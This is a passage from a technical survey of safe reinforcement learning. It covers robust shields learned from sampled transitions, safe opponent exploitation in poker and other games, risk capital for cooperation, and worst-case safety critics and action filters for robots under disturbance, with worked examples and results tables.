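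Near-optimality means that the learner loses little reward by using the shield. The best safe policy in the real environment may look unsafe in the learned model, where the opponent can pick worse probabilities than the true ones. Suppose its worst-case risk there exceeds the limit by δ, and some other policy has a worst-case risk κ below the limit. A learner that chooses between the two at the start of each run, taking the safer one with probability δ/(κ + δ), exactly meets the limit. If κ is 0.02 and δ is 0.005, it has to take the safer policy in 20% of runs. If more data reduce δ to 0.0005, that share falls to about 2.4%.

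Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with discounted rewards, the loss is at most a fraction of the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the ranges narrow and β approaches its exact value. Their similar bound for undiscounted rewards depends on how long a run can take to settle into a safe or a bad outcome. Their general estimate of that time grows exponentially with the number of states, so for realistic models the bound gives little idea of the actual loss.

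Both guarantees require a finite abstraction that keeps everything relevant to safety. The real environment may be infinite, but any two states that the abstraction merges must allow the same actions and have the same probabilities of moving to each abstract state. Near-optimality also requires that the history of abstract states and actions determines the full history. An abstraction that leaves out Pacman's coins meets this requirement because Pacman's path determines which coins are left, but one that leaves out something that varies at random does not.

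The opponent can choose different probabilities for every state and action, and change them at every visit. This assumption makes the worst case easier to compute, but it ignores any connection between the probabilities. If a robot slips equally often on every tile, samples from one tile could improve the estimates for the others, but the shield uses them only for that tile. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general when the probabilities are linked across states.

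### Media Streaming, Colour Bomb and Pacman

The experiments use three tasks, each in two versions. In Media Streaming, the learner fills a buffer of data packets quickly or slowly and loses reward whenever the buffer is empty. In Colour Bomb, a robot on a 15-by-15 grid looks for coloured zones, and outside the medic zones 10% of its moves go wrong. In Pacman, the learner collects coins in a maze with one ghost, which moves partly at random. In the slippery version, 10% of the learner's moves also go wrong.

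| Task | States used by the shield | Requirement | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 1,040 | Fill quickly at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media Streaming, alternative | 2,222 | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Colour Bomb | 225 | Never touch a bomb | 0.5 |
| Colour Bomb with medics | 4,950 | After touching a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for another step | 0.99 |
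| Pacman | 4,624 | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pacman, slippery | 4,624 | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used single estimates of them, and two were robust, one with a known transition graph and one without. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and built the robust shields with 95% confidence. They trained a PPO learner under each shield with three random seeds, and used 15 episodes to estimate how often it met the requirement.

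Whenever a robust shield could be built, the learner met the requirement at least as often as it had to. With few samples, it was much safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the number of samples grew, its reward approached that of the learner whose shield used the true probabilities. The learner whose shield used a single estimate of each probability often earned a high reward, notably in Pacman, but it frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples.

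For some tasks, it was impossible to build a robust shield from too few samples. In slippery Pacman, the probability ranges were so wide that the worst-case risk at the start was already above the limit of 0.5, although the real environment allowed safe policies. The shield without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out unobserved transitions.

The comparison between the shields is convincing because it agrees with the theory, but 15 episodes are too few to check the stricter requirements. The Colour Bomb task with medics allows a failure rate of only 1%, yet a policy that failed 5% of the time would have a 46% chance of passing all 15 episodes. The original Media Streaming task is also an easy test because the number of quick fills depends only on the learner's own choices, so sampling errors cannot make the shield unsafe if the graph is known.

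The learner in these experiments chose how to mix two actions but not its own budgets. The software gave every next state its minimum β plus the same surplus, much as Brahmanage and Kumar do. In the two-state example, the surplus would be 0.04, making the budgets 0.34 and 0.04 instead of 0.30 and 0.05. This is still safe, but it removes some of the freedom that the optimality proofs rely on. In Heck and colleagues' model, both states would get a budget of one half, so the learner could not take the dangerous action every time in one state and never in the other.

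### Learning without a simulator

Sampling every action in every state requires a simulator that can start in any state. With 20,000 samples for each action in each state, even the 225-state Colour Bomb grid needs 22.5 million simulated steps before the learner starts. Some of the sampled actions are dangerous, and the shield offers no protection during sampling, so the samples cannot safely be collected on a real robot.

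Brorholt studies a learner that can start only from the initial state and collects its data as it goes. The designer knows the transition graph, and the shield updates its ranges during training. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield forbids it. But the learner then collects no more data about the action, so the range may never narrow. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, which helps the learner explore but may break the limit.

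Using recorded data avoids new experiments. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the ranges from a fixed dataset and computes its shield from the worst probabilities in them. Brahmanage and Kumar, who estimate costs without ranges, trained their method on records of ships in the Singapore Strait. Their simulated ship completed its route in 88% of tests, versus 73% for CAPS. Its rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, versus 0.23 for CAPS and 0.30 for the recorded ships.

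*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield, ProSh, that needs no model of the environment. A neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost of each action. The learner proposes a mixture of actions with a budget for each. If the total is too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the total is within the limit. ProSh also gives every next state the same surplus over its estimated minimum cost.

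If the critic's estimates are wrong by at most Δ for every state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most the initial budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as large as the whole cost limit in most of the paper's tests. The paper's setting has no opponent, and its proof that the shield preserves the best reward covers only deterministic environments.

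ProSh mostly stayed within the cost limit in tests on six simulated robot tasks, with three seeds per task. In the two tasks that restrict speed, it stayed within the limit throughout training. In the two where the robot circles inside a boundary, it stayed within the limit after a short initial period. In the last two, where the robot has to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but the variation between seeds extended above it. The only method that was safer on those two tasks earned almost no reward.

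### Budgets that must hold on every run

All these budgets limit average cost. If the actual total cost must never exceed the limit, the budget rule is simpler. Every next state gets the limit minus the costs so far, and the learner may take an action only if it can then keep later costs within that amount whatever happens. Against an opponent, this is the shield game with a limit of zero, played on states that also record past costs, so the deletion algorithm solves it.

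McMahan uses the same enlarged states for games in which each player must stay within a budget at all times. This produces an action-constrained game, where the available actions depend on how much of the budget each player has used. One player's choice can also affect which actions keep the others within budget, so the constraints apply to combinations of actions. McMahan solves these games with a series of linear programs.

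Finding a policy within the budgets is NP-hard in general, but McMahan's exact algorithm is fast when the costs can be written with only a few digits. A second algorithm rounds the costs and is fast when no single cost is too large relative to the budget, but its policies may slightly exceed the budgets.

The guarantee in these games is weaker than a safe action set's in one respect. McMahan looks for an equilibrium, a joint policy that keeps every player within budget and that no player can profitably leave without breaking a budget. A player is sure to stay within its own budget only while the others follow the joint policy, so an opponent that breaks the rules could still push it over budget.

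## Safe play against a weak opponent in poker

A learner can also add to its budget when its opponent plays badly. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses this to win extra money from weak players in games such as poker without giving up the result that careful play guarantees. Two players play many rounds of a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses.

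### Strategies that are safe up to epsilon

In a zero-sum game, the value v is the highest average payoff per round that a player can guarantee against any opponent. The cost is how far the player's expected winnings fall below v. Unlike the costs in the earlier constructions, it can be negative, which happens when the player expects to win more than v.

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy (game theory's word for a policy) ε-safe if its expected payoff is at least v − ε whatever the opponent does, where v is the game's value. The set of all such strategies, SAFE(ε), is a safe action set for a budget of ε, and its members are mixtures of actions. SAFE(0) is the set of the player's equilibrium strategies, which guarantee v.

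In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, v is 0, and only playing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees it. Always playing rock is 1-safe, since an opponent that always plays paper wins every round. Many strategies lie between these two. For example, a player that chooses rock with probability 7/12, scissors with probability 4/12 and paper with probability 1/12 wins an average of 0.5 a round against an opponent that always plays scissors. At worst, this player loses an average of 0.25 a round, so the strategy is 0.25-safe.

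Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability wins nothing on average, even against an opponent that always plays scissors. McCracken and Bowling describe a rock-paper-scissors programming competition in which a program that played at random came 20th out of 25. Most of the other programs tried to predict their opponents' moves. But a player that acts on predictions no longer chooses the three moves equally, so an opponent that can predict its choices will win. The opponent may even play scissors for a while to lure the player into playing rock.

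### Paying for risks with the opponent's mistakes

Ganzfried and Sandholm's solution is to let the player risk only what the opponent has already given away. The player keeps a budget k, which starts at 0, and a model of the opponent, which is an estimate of how it plays based on its past moves. Each round has three steps:

1. From SAFE(k), choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the model.
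2. Play it and observe the opponent's move.
3. Add to k the expected payoff of the chosen strategy against that move, minus v.

The new budget is k + u(σ, b) − v, where σ is the chosen strategy, b is the opponent's move and u(σ, b) is the expected payoff.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses 3 whatever the player does. The value of the game is still 0, because a sensible opponent never uses that move. In the first round the player has no budget, so it plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The opponent makes the losing move, and the player's budget rises to 3.

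If the model now predicts scissors, the player can play rock, which risks 1. If the opponent plays paper, the budget falls to 2. Two more losses like this bring it to 0, and the player returns to the even mixture. It has then won 3 and lost 3, for a total of 0, which is what the even mixture guarantees. If the opponent does play scissors, the player wins 1 and its budget rises to 4, so it can keep taking such risks. The gift of 3 would also cover twelve rounds of the 0.25-safe mixture.

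The method is safe because a strategy from SAFE(k) has an expected payoff of at least v − k, which keeps the budget from falling below 0. After T rounds, the budget equals the sum of the expected payoffs minus T · v. The expected total is therefore at least T · v against every opponent. This includes an opponent that plays badly on purpose to set a trap, since it can win back at most what it lost by doing so.

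### Why lucky wins do not count

The player must credit the expected payoff of its strategy, not the money it happened to win. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player mixes evenly in the first round and treats a win as budget, which it spends by playing rock in the second round. An opponent that knows this plays paper in the second round. There are three equally likely cases:

- The player wins 1 and then loses it again.
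- The player loses 1, has no budget, and breaks even on average in the second round.
- The first round is a tie, and the player again breaks even on average.

The expected total is −1/3, below the guaranteed 0. This player loses again what it won by luck, while its losses from bad luck remain, so the two don't cancel out over many rounds as they otherwise would. Under the correct rule, the player credits itself with nothing after the first round, because the even mixture has an expected payoff of 0 against every move.

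### When safe exploitation is possible

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the budget never rises above 0, because every move does equally well against the even mixture. Ganzfried and Sandholm call an opponent's strategy a gift if the player has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent's strategy is a gift. The fourth move in the example is a gift, and so are many common mistakes in poker.

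A player cannot avoid this by taking a small risk first and hoping to win back any loss. The opponent could inflict the loss in that round and then play its own equilibrium strategy, which would hold the player to an average of at most v in every later round. Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier method, in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (2011), played a best response to a model of the opponent and had no worst-case guarantee. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in the 2011 paper that no method could exploit an opponent in any game without risking an average below v.

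A player that accepts a small loss can exploit opponents even without gifts. McCracken and Bowling's earlier algorithm uses the same budget rule but adds an allowance to the budget every round. In rock-paper-scissors the allowance is 1/t in round t, so the expected loss over 1,000 rounds can reach about 7.5, but the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm on the 24 programs in the competition that made predictions. They let each program in turn choose its moves through the algorithm and ran 50 tournaments, with 1,000 rounds per match. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher than before, and none significantly lower. All 24 won more than they lost with the algorithm, including five that had net losses without it.

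*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines equilibrium play with regret minimisation, a family of learning methods that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed strategy. It proves that a player can exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games "with essentially no expected risk". The risk cannot be exactly zero in a game without gifts.

### Gifts when the cards are hidden

Gifts are harder to measure in poker, because a move may be a mistake with one card and correct with another. Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the game, has two players and three cards. Each player puts £1 into the pot and receives a card. The first player bets another £1 or passes without betting (checks). After a bet, the second player must match it (call) or give up the pot (fold). After a check, the second player may bet, and the first must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The value for the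 first player is −1/18 of a pound per hand, because the second player sees the first player's action before choosing.

If the second player calls a bet with the lowest card, it always loses an extra £1. The first player can't credit itself with the whole pound, because the gain also depended on the deal. In one equilibrium strategy, the first player always bets with the highest card, never bets with the middle one, and bets a third of the time with the lowest. The second player therefore faces a bet while holding the lowest card only when the first player holds the highest, which happens in one deal out of six. The mistake raises the strategy's expected winnings by 1/6 of a pound, which is the amount the first player can credit itself with.

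To work out the credit in general, the player assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly with every card except the one it showed. With this cautious assumption, the player may miss chances to exploit the opponent, but on average it never credits itself with more than its strategy earns. For example, an opponent that always calls with the lowest card gives away 1/6 of a pound per hand on average, but the player sees the mistake in only one hand out of six, so the budget grows by only 1/36 of a pound per hand.

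### Results in Kuhn poker

Ganzfried and Sandholm propose several ways to use the budget. The three-step rule above is their "Risk What You've Won in Expectation" algorithm. A second algorithm plays an equilibrium strategy until the budget covers the worst-case loss of a full best response to the opponent model, then switches to that best response. A third saves the budget and exploits the opponent only near the end.

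Jeary and Turrini adapted all three and compared them with a fixed equilibrium strategy. They used two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with bets of £1 to £4. The table shows average winnings per hand, in pounds, for the version with four bet sizes. The value of that game for the first player is −0.0556. The "slightly flawed" opponent stays close to equilibrium, and the "switching" opponent plays at random for 100 hands, then a perfect response for 900. Each result is an average over 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands.

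| First player's method | Random opponent | Slightly flawed | Switching | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy only | 0.2389 | −0.0269 | −0.0176 | −0.0556 |
| Save the budget for the end | 0.3206 | −0.0265 | −0.0287 | −0.0556 |
| Exploit fully when the budget allows | 0.4453 | −0.0175 | −0.0071 | −0.0551 |
| Risk the budget in every hand | 0.5826 | −0.0097 | 0.0024 | −0.0556 |

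Risking the budget in every hand more than doubled the winnings against the random opponent without reducing them against the equilibrium opponent. It also did well against the switching opponent, although that opponent played perfectly in nine hands out of ten. Saving the budget did worse there than never exploiting, probably because the opponent was no longer weak when the exploitation began. In the six-card game, winnings against the random opponent also rose substantially, from 0.1407 to 0.2701, but winnings against the slightly flawed opponent hardly rose.

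The best method in the table also takes the most computation, because it has to search SAFE(k) in every hand. Jeary and Turrini suggest that exploiting fully when the budget is large enough may be more practical, because it needs only an ordinary best response.

### Poker games too large to solve

All of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, but nobody can compute one for the larger forms of poker. Two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em has about 10^161 decision points. Programs for such games group similar hands and bet sizes together, solve this simplified version, and translate the solution back to the full game. The translated strategy guarantees less than v, the value of the game.

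Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against v′, the amount that the player's starting strategy guarantees. In the game with four bet sizes, a strategy computed only for £1 bets has a v′ of −0.2972. When the player risked its budget in every hand, its result against the switching opponent improved from −0.2232 to −0.1547.

A worse starting strategy can even win more. In the six-card game, a player that started from a strategy for three cards earned 0.4813 a hand against the random opponent, compared with 0.2701 for one that started near equilibrium. With a lower v′, the opponent gives a gift whenever it fails to fully exploit the player's flaws, so the budget grows faster. But the player's guarantee is weaker, at −0.0978 instead of −0.0611. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adopts a similar standard called adaptation safety,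 which requires that trying to exploit an opponent must not make a program easier to exploit than it already was.

Another approach assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the best strategy under this assumption is also the best one in SAFE(ε) for some ε, and extends the idea to games with more than two players. But the player cannot read ε directly from p. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) therefore computes the exact worst-case loss of each candidate strategy and uses it to decide how much to risk between hands. This requires a game small enough for a computer to search completely.

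### Risk capital and cooperation

In games that are not zero-sum, a player can also risk its budget on cooperation. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) calls this budget risk capital. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 1. Defecting guarantees at least 0.25, so cooperating risks 0.25, and a player with no budget must defect to stay completely safe.

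A small initial budget can grow quickly. Suppose the player starts with a budget of 0.01, and its partner cooperates in each round with the probability that the player used in the previous round. The player can cooperate with probability 0.04, which loses 0.01 on average if the partner defects. In the next round the player defects, and the partner's 4% chance of cooperating brings in 0.03 on average. That gain lets the player cooperate with probability 0.12 in round three. Repeating the pattern raises the probability to 0.36 in round five, and in round seven the player can cooperate with certainty. Roman and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, the reward lost by starting cautiously stops growing after a certain number of rounds, however long the game lasts.

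The ARCTIC algorithm gives weight 1 − ε to the possibility that the other player is an adversary and weight ε to the possibility that it is a partner that rewards cooperation. The weight ε is the risk capital, which rises or falls each round by the difference between the expected payoff and the guaranteed amount. If two such players start with no capital and never make a mistake, they defect forever, because neither ever earns more than 0.25. In the simpler simulations, 5% of actions were random, which gave the players a chance to start cooperating.

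Roman and colleagues also trained neural networks to play 100 rounds. Mutual defection earns 25 in total and full cooperation earns 75. The table shows the first player's score.

| First player | Against a copy of itself | Against a trusting player | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.01 | 70.29 | 25.00 |
| Trusting player | 55.21 | 55.21 | 9.89 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 34.12 | 57.84 | 24.82 |
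| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 45.35 | 56.23 | 24.64 |

ARCTIC lost little to the adversary and earned more than the ordinary learner when it played a copy of itself, but it still fell far short of full cooperation. With no initial capital, it scored slightly below the guaranteed 25 against the adversary, presumably because a trained network follows the rule only approximately.

Initial capital mattered more in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a partner that cooperates. It raised ARCTIC's score against itself from 27.02 to 73.36 and lowered its score against an adversary only from 24.85 to 24.60. Ordinary learners scored 99.53 against copies of themselves but 0.13 against an adversary.

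ARCTIC requires the guaranteed value and a specification of which behaviour counts as cooperation, and both are harder to determine in larger games. Its guarantee also allows a selfish partner to take most of the gains, as long as the player gets slightly more than it could have secured alone. To deal with such partners, *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to several types of opponent but switches to a policy that enforces a fair share if there is evidence of exploitation.

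## Learned safety critics for robots under disturbance

A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, unlike the finite set of situations in poker, so a computer cannot solve the safety game by going through the states one at a time. Li and colleagues instead train neural networks to estimate which actions are safe under the worst disturbance. Their algorithm, the dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), approximates an exact method for finite games. They prove that the exact method keeps the system safe, but the proof does not extend to the networks.

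### The lowest margin still to come

DRAC's constraint must hold at every step of every run, whereas a robot that falls in one run out of twenty could still meet a limit on expected cost. The learner therefore has no budget to track and can randomize among safe actions with any probabilities, as with the shield for a limit of zero.

A function h(s) gives the margin by which state s satisfies the constraint, and is negative only if s violates it. If a pole must lean by no more than 0.2 radians, for example, h can be 0.2 minus the size of the lean. With several constraints, h is the smallest of their margins.

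The safety value M(s) is the lowest margin that will occur from s onwards if the learner tries to keep it high and the opponent tries to make it low. The state, the learner's action a and the opponent's action b together fix the next state s′, so any randomness in the world has to count as the opponent's choice. The recursion is:

M(s, a, b) = min{ h(s), M(s′) }

M(s) = max over a of min over b of M(s, a, b)

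The recursion for worst-case cost sums the costs of all steps, but the safety critic's recursion keeps only the smallest safety margin, because a large margin later cannot make up for a violation now.

In the four-level water tank, let the margin be 1 at levels 2 and 3, 0 at levels 1 and 4, and −1 at levels 0 and 5. Level 2 has a margin of 1 but a safety value of 0, because the opponent can lower the tank to level 1 if the learner closes the valve and raise it to level 4 if the learner opens it.

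### Why the safe actions keep the robot safe

The robust invariant set contains the states with M(s) ≥ 0. The safe action set is

A(s) = all actions a with M(s, a, b) ≥ 0 for every b.

If the robot is in the robust invariant set and takes an action from A(s), then M(s, a, b) is at least 0 whatever the opponent does. Since M(s, a, b) is the smaller of h(s) and M(s′), both of these are also at least 0. The present state therefore satisfies the constraint, because h(s) is at least 0, and the next state is also in the robust invariant set, because M(s′) is at least 0. The next state then has a safe action of its own, so the same argument applies at every later step and the robot never violates the constraint.

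### Why learning needs a discount

The recursion for M can have many solutions, a defect that is not apparent from the proof. For example, a state with a margin of 1 that always leads back to itself has a safety value of 1, but any M up to 1 satisfies its recursion, M = min{1, M}. A learner that starts from a guess of −5 and applies the recursion repeatedly will stay at −5.

Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, with γ between 0 and 1:

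M(s, a, b) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min{ h(s), M(s′) }

Each application now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the same solution from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, a guess of −5 becomes −4.4, then −3.86, and gradually approaches 1.

Discounting can make the value positive in a state where a violation is certain. Suppose the margin is 1 for T steps and −1 from then on. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γ^T. With γ = 0.99, this is negative if the violation is at most 68 steps away and positive if it is further away. The proof above uses the undiscounted recursion, and Li and colleagues assume that γ is close enough to 1 that the difference doesn't matter.

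*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) uses a simpler discounted recursion, M = γ · min{ h(s), M(s′) }. Its value is negative exactly when a violation lies ahead, however far away. But if the margins are bounded, every safe state has a value of exactly 0, because the discount shrinks distant margins toward 0. A neural network's estimate of 0 can easily be slightly negative, which would make a safe state look unsafe.

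### A safety policy and a task policy

Nobody knows the robust invariant set in advance, so Li and colleagues' exact method, dual policy iteration, finds it while also learning the task. It improves two policies in turn. The safety policy ignores reward and tries to keep the margin high. The task policy tries to earn reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the safety value of the current safety policy against the worst opponent.
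2. In every state, change the safety policy to the action with the highest worst-case safety value. Repeat steps 1 and 2 as often as desired.
3. Compute the task policy's expected reward against the worst opponent.
4. In states where the safety policy can guarantee safety, change the task policy to the mixture of safe actions with the best worst-case reward. In all other states, copy the safety policy.

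Suppose the initial safety policy for the four-level tank always closes the valve. The opponent can then drain the tank from any level, so no state is safe yet. With γ = 0.9, the discounted safety values at levels 1 to 4 are about −0.90, −0.71, −0.54 and −0.49. They rise with the level because a fuller tank takes longer to drain. Step 2 therefore changes the policy to open the valve at levels 1 and 2 and keep it closed at levels 3 and 4. The new policy keeps the tank within its limits from all four levels. Step 4 then lets the task policy choose either action at level 2, since both are safe there. Without discounting, draining the tank later would be no better than draining it sooner, and the method could get stuck on the original policy.

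The safety values never fall from one round to the next, so the set of safe states can only grow until it is the whole robust invariant set. Each intermediate set is already sound, because it belongs to a policy that can keep the system safe. Inside the set, the task policy plays an ordinary two-player game with fewer actions, and Li and colleagues prove that it converges to the best worst-case reward. Outside the set, where the worst opponent can always force a violation, the task policy aims to keep the violation small and return to the set instead of maximizing reward.

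With a finite model, a computer could find the whole safe set first and then learn the task within it. Li and colleagues advise against this order for neural networks. A safety network that finished training first would have learned from different states than the task policy later visits, so its estimates for those later states could be poor.

### Two learned opponents and a multiplier

For a robot with continuous actions, a computer cannot try every disturbance to find the worst, so DRAC trains two neural networks to find bad ones. The safety opponent is trained to lower the safety value, and the performance opponent is trained to lower the reward. Whenever DRAC collects data, it picks one of the two at random to supply the disturbance. Other networks represent the task policy and the safety policy, and critics estimate the safety value and the expected reward. DRAC is built on soft actor-critic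 (SAC), a standard algorithm for learning continuous actions.

It is also impossible to list all the safe actions. DRAC therefore trains the task policy to maximise

expected reward + λ(s) · safety value,

where another network, the multiplier network, supplies the weight λ(s). The weight rises in states where the task policy's action has a negative safety value and falls where the safety value is positive. In states that seem to be outside the robust invariant set, training pushes λ(s) towards a fixed maximum. The safety value then dominates, which imitates copying the safety policy.

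So the deep version of DRAC is a penalty method with a separate weight for each state. The trained task policy can still choose an action with a negative safety value, and no shield blocks it.

### A cart, a racing car and a walker

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on three simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart carrying a pole must reach a target quickly without letting the pole lean by more than 0.2. The learner's force is between −1 and 1, and the opponent's is between −0.5 and 0.5. In RacingCar, a four-wheeled car follows the edge of a region and must stay between two boundaries. The learner has two controls, each between −1 and 1, and the opponent has two, each between −0.25 and 0.25. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot walks as far as it can with little effort while keeping its torso nearly upright and at a height between 1.0 and 1.8. The opponent pushes on its torso and feet.

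They trained each method with five random seeds. They let episodes continue after a violation, so that a method could not learn to avoid violations merely to keep the rest of the episode's reward. They then compared how the methods performed with no opponent, against DRAC's safety opponent and against DRAC's performance opponent.

| Method | How it handles safety | No opponent | Either opponent |
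|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Rew | Bonus reward for obeying the constraint | Heavy violations | Heavy violations |
| RSAC-Rew | The same bonus, with an opponent during training | Heavy violations | Heavy violations |
| SAC-Lag | Learned penalty on cost | Safe | Violations |
| RAC | Safety value that assumes no disturbance | Safe | Violations |
| SAC-RIS | DRAC without the performance opponent | Safe | Safe |
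| DRAC | Safety value under the worst disturbance | Safe | Safe |

SAC-RIS stayed safe under the performance opponent despite never having trained against that opponent. This fits the theory, since a safe action is safe against every opponent, whatever its goal. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, and it also earned more than SAC-Lag and RAC when there was no opponent.

The comparison favours DRAC in one respect. SAC-Lag and RAC trained without any disturbance, so their failure under one is unsurprising.

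A larger problem is that both test opponents came from DRAC's own training. Unlike Littman, Li and colleagues did not train a new challenger against each finished policy, so some disturbance within the same limits might still make DRAC fail.

In the definition of the safe action set, the opponent responds to the learner's action. DRAC's safety opponent receives only the state and trains against the safety policy, so DRAC may underestimate the danger of the task policy's action. Suppose the safety policy would steer a car left, where the most dangerous push is also to the left. If the task policy steers right, a push to the right may be much worse, but DRAC still evaluates the action against the push to the left. The safety critic can also be wrong, and Li and colleagues give no bound on how its errors affect safety.

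### Correcting the action while the robot runs

A robot can also use the safety value to filter its actions while it operates, which again restricts what it can do. The simplest filter allows the task policy's action if the next state's safety value will be non-negative under any disturbance, and otherwise switches to the safety policy. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies this filter to world models, which are learned models that predict the results of actions.

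Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the sudden switch with a gradual correction. Their filter picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

min over b of M(s, a, b) ≥ β(M(s)),

where β is an increasing function that is 0 at 0 and never larger than its input. If β(m) is 0.9m, for example, the safety value may fall by at most 10% in one step, so the filter starts to correct the robot well before it reaches the edge of the safe region. An allowed action always exists inside that region, because the safest action keeps the worst-case value at M(s).

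With exact safety values, both filters would keep the robot safe forever. With learned values, they performed very differently on a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 36 numbers. In 50 trials against a trained disturbance, the robot stayed safe in 100% of trials with the gradual filter, 38% with the switching filter and 16% with no filter. Much of the difference is probably because the switching filter does nothing until the robot is close to the edge of the safe set, where even a small error in the learned values can let a fatal action through. The gradual filter also changed the task policy's actions less overall.

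### One value for reward and safety

A filter does not change what the task policy has learned. If the policy learned without the constraint, it may keep heading for states that the filter won't let it enter. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combine reward and safety in one joint value, J. (A Bellman operator is the update that a recursion such as the one for M applies to every state.) For a non-negative reward r,

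J(s, a, b) = (1 − γ) · min{ r, K · h(s) } + γ · min{ r + E[J(s′)], K · M(s, a, b) }.

Here E[J(s′)] is the average joint value of the next state when the learner chooses the best action there and the opponent chooses the worst response. M is the safety value of the learner's current policy, and K is a large constant. The second minimum caps the value of future reward. Suppose an action would earn a total reward of 50. If its safety value is 0.1 and K is 1,000, the cap is 100 and has no effect. If its safety value is −0.1, the cap is −100, so no amount of reward can make the action attractive.

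K must be large, or the cap will also reduce the value of safe actions. With K = 100, the safe action in the example would have a cap of 10, and the learner would stay further from danger than it needs to. Rao and colleagues prove that the cap never reduces the value of a safe action if K is at least

(2 − γ) · R / ((1 − γ) · δ),

where R is the largest reward in one step and δ is the lowest safety value that safe policies have anywhere in the safe region. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, K has to be at least 10,100. If safe policies can touch the edge of the safe region, δ is 0 and no finite K is certain to be enough, although the loss shrinks to zero as K grows if staying slightly further from the edge costs little reward.

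DRAC needs a separate safety policy, but here a single policy serves both purposes. This makes convergence harder to prove, because the policy depends on J, J depends on the policy's safety value, and a tiny change in J can switch the policy to a different action. Rao and colleagues update the safety value much faster than J so it keeps up with the policy. For finite models, they prove that the learner converges to the best safe policy. The proof assumes the values are already close to values that separate safe from unsafe actions, and that the safety values stay clearly negative for unsafe actions. The proof covers only the finished policy. Safety during training would also require a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore.

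They checked the method on a problem small enough to solve exactly, with 60,379 states and no disturbance. An object moves along a line and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at 1.2. No method violated the constraint. The table shows how far each method's total reward fell short, on average, of the best safe policy's.

| Method | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
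| Choose the safe action with the highest reward value, learned without the constraint | 0.301 |
| Choose the safe action closest to the unconstrained choice | 0.301 |
| Switch to the safest action when the unconstrained choice is unsafe | 0.452 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |

The first method used the exact set of safe actions but still lost reward, because its reward values assumed that unsafe actions would be available later. Rao and colleagues computed the best safe policy by allowing only safe actions from the start, as DRAC's exact version does. The joint value matched that policy only with the largest K. So when a computer can find the safe action set exactly, learning inside it is simpler and has no constant to tune.

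The joint value is more useful for large problems. Its deep version, JointSAC, learned eleven simulated robot tasks in which an opponent pushed the robot's torso. The baselines also trained against an opponent, so the comparison is fairer than DRAC's. Each entry below gives the average reward and number of violating steps per episode, over five seeds and 1,500 test episodes.

| Task | JointSAC | Switching filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
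|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, must not fall | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker, must not fall | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Cheetah with speed limit | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker with speed limit | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

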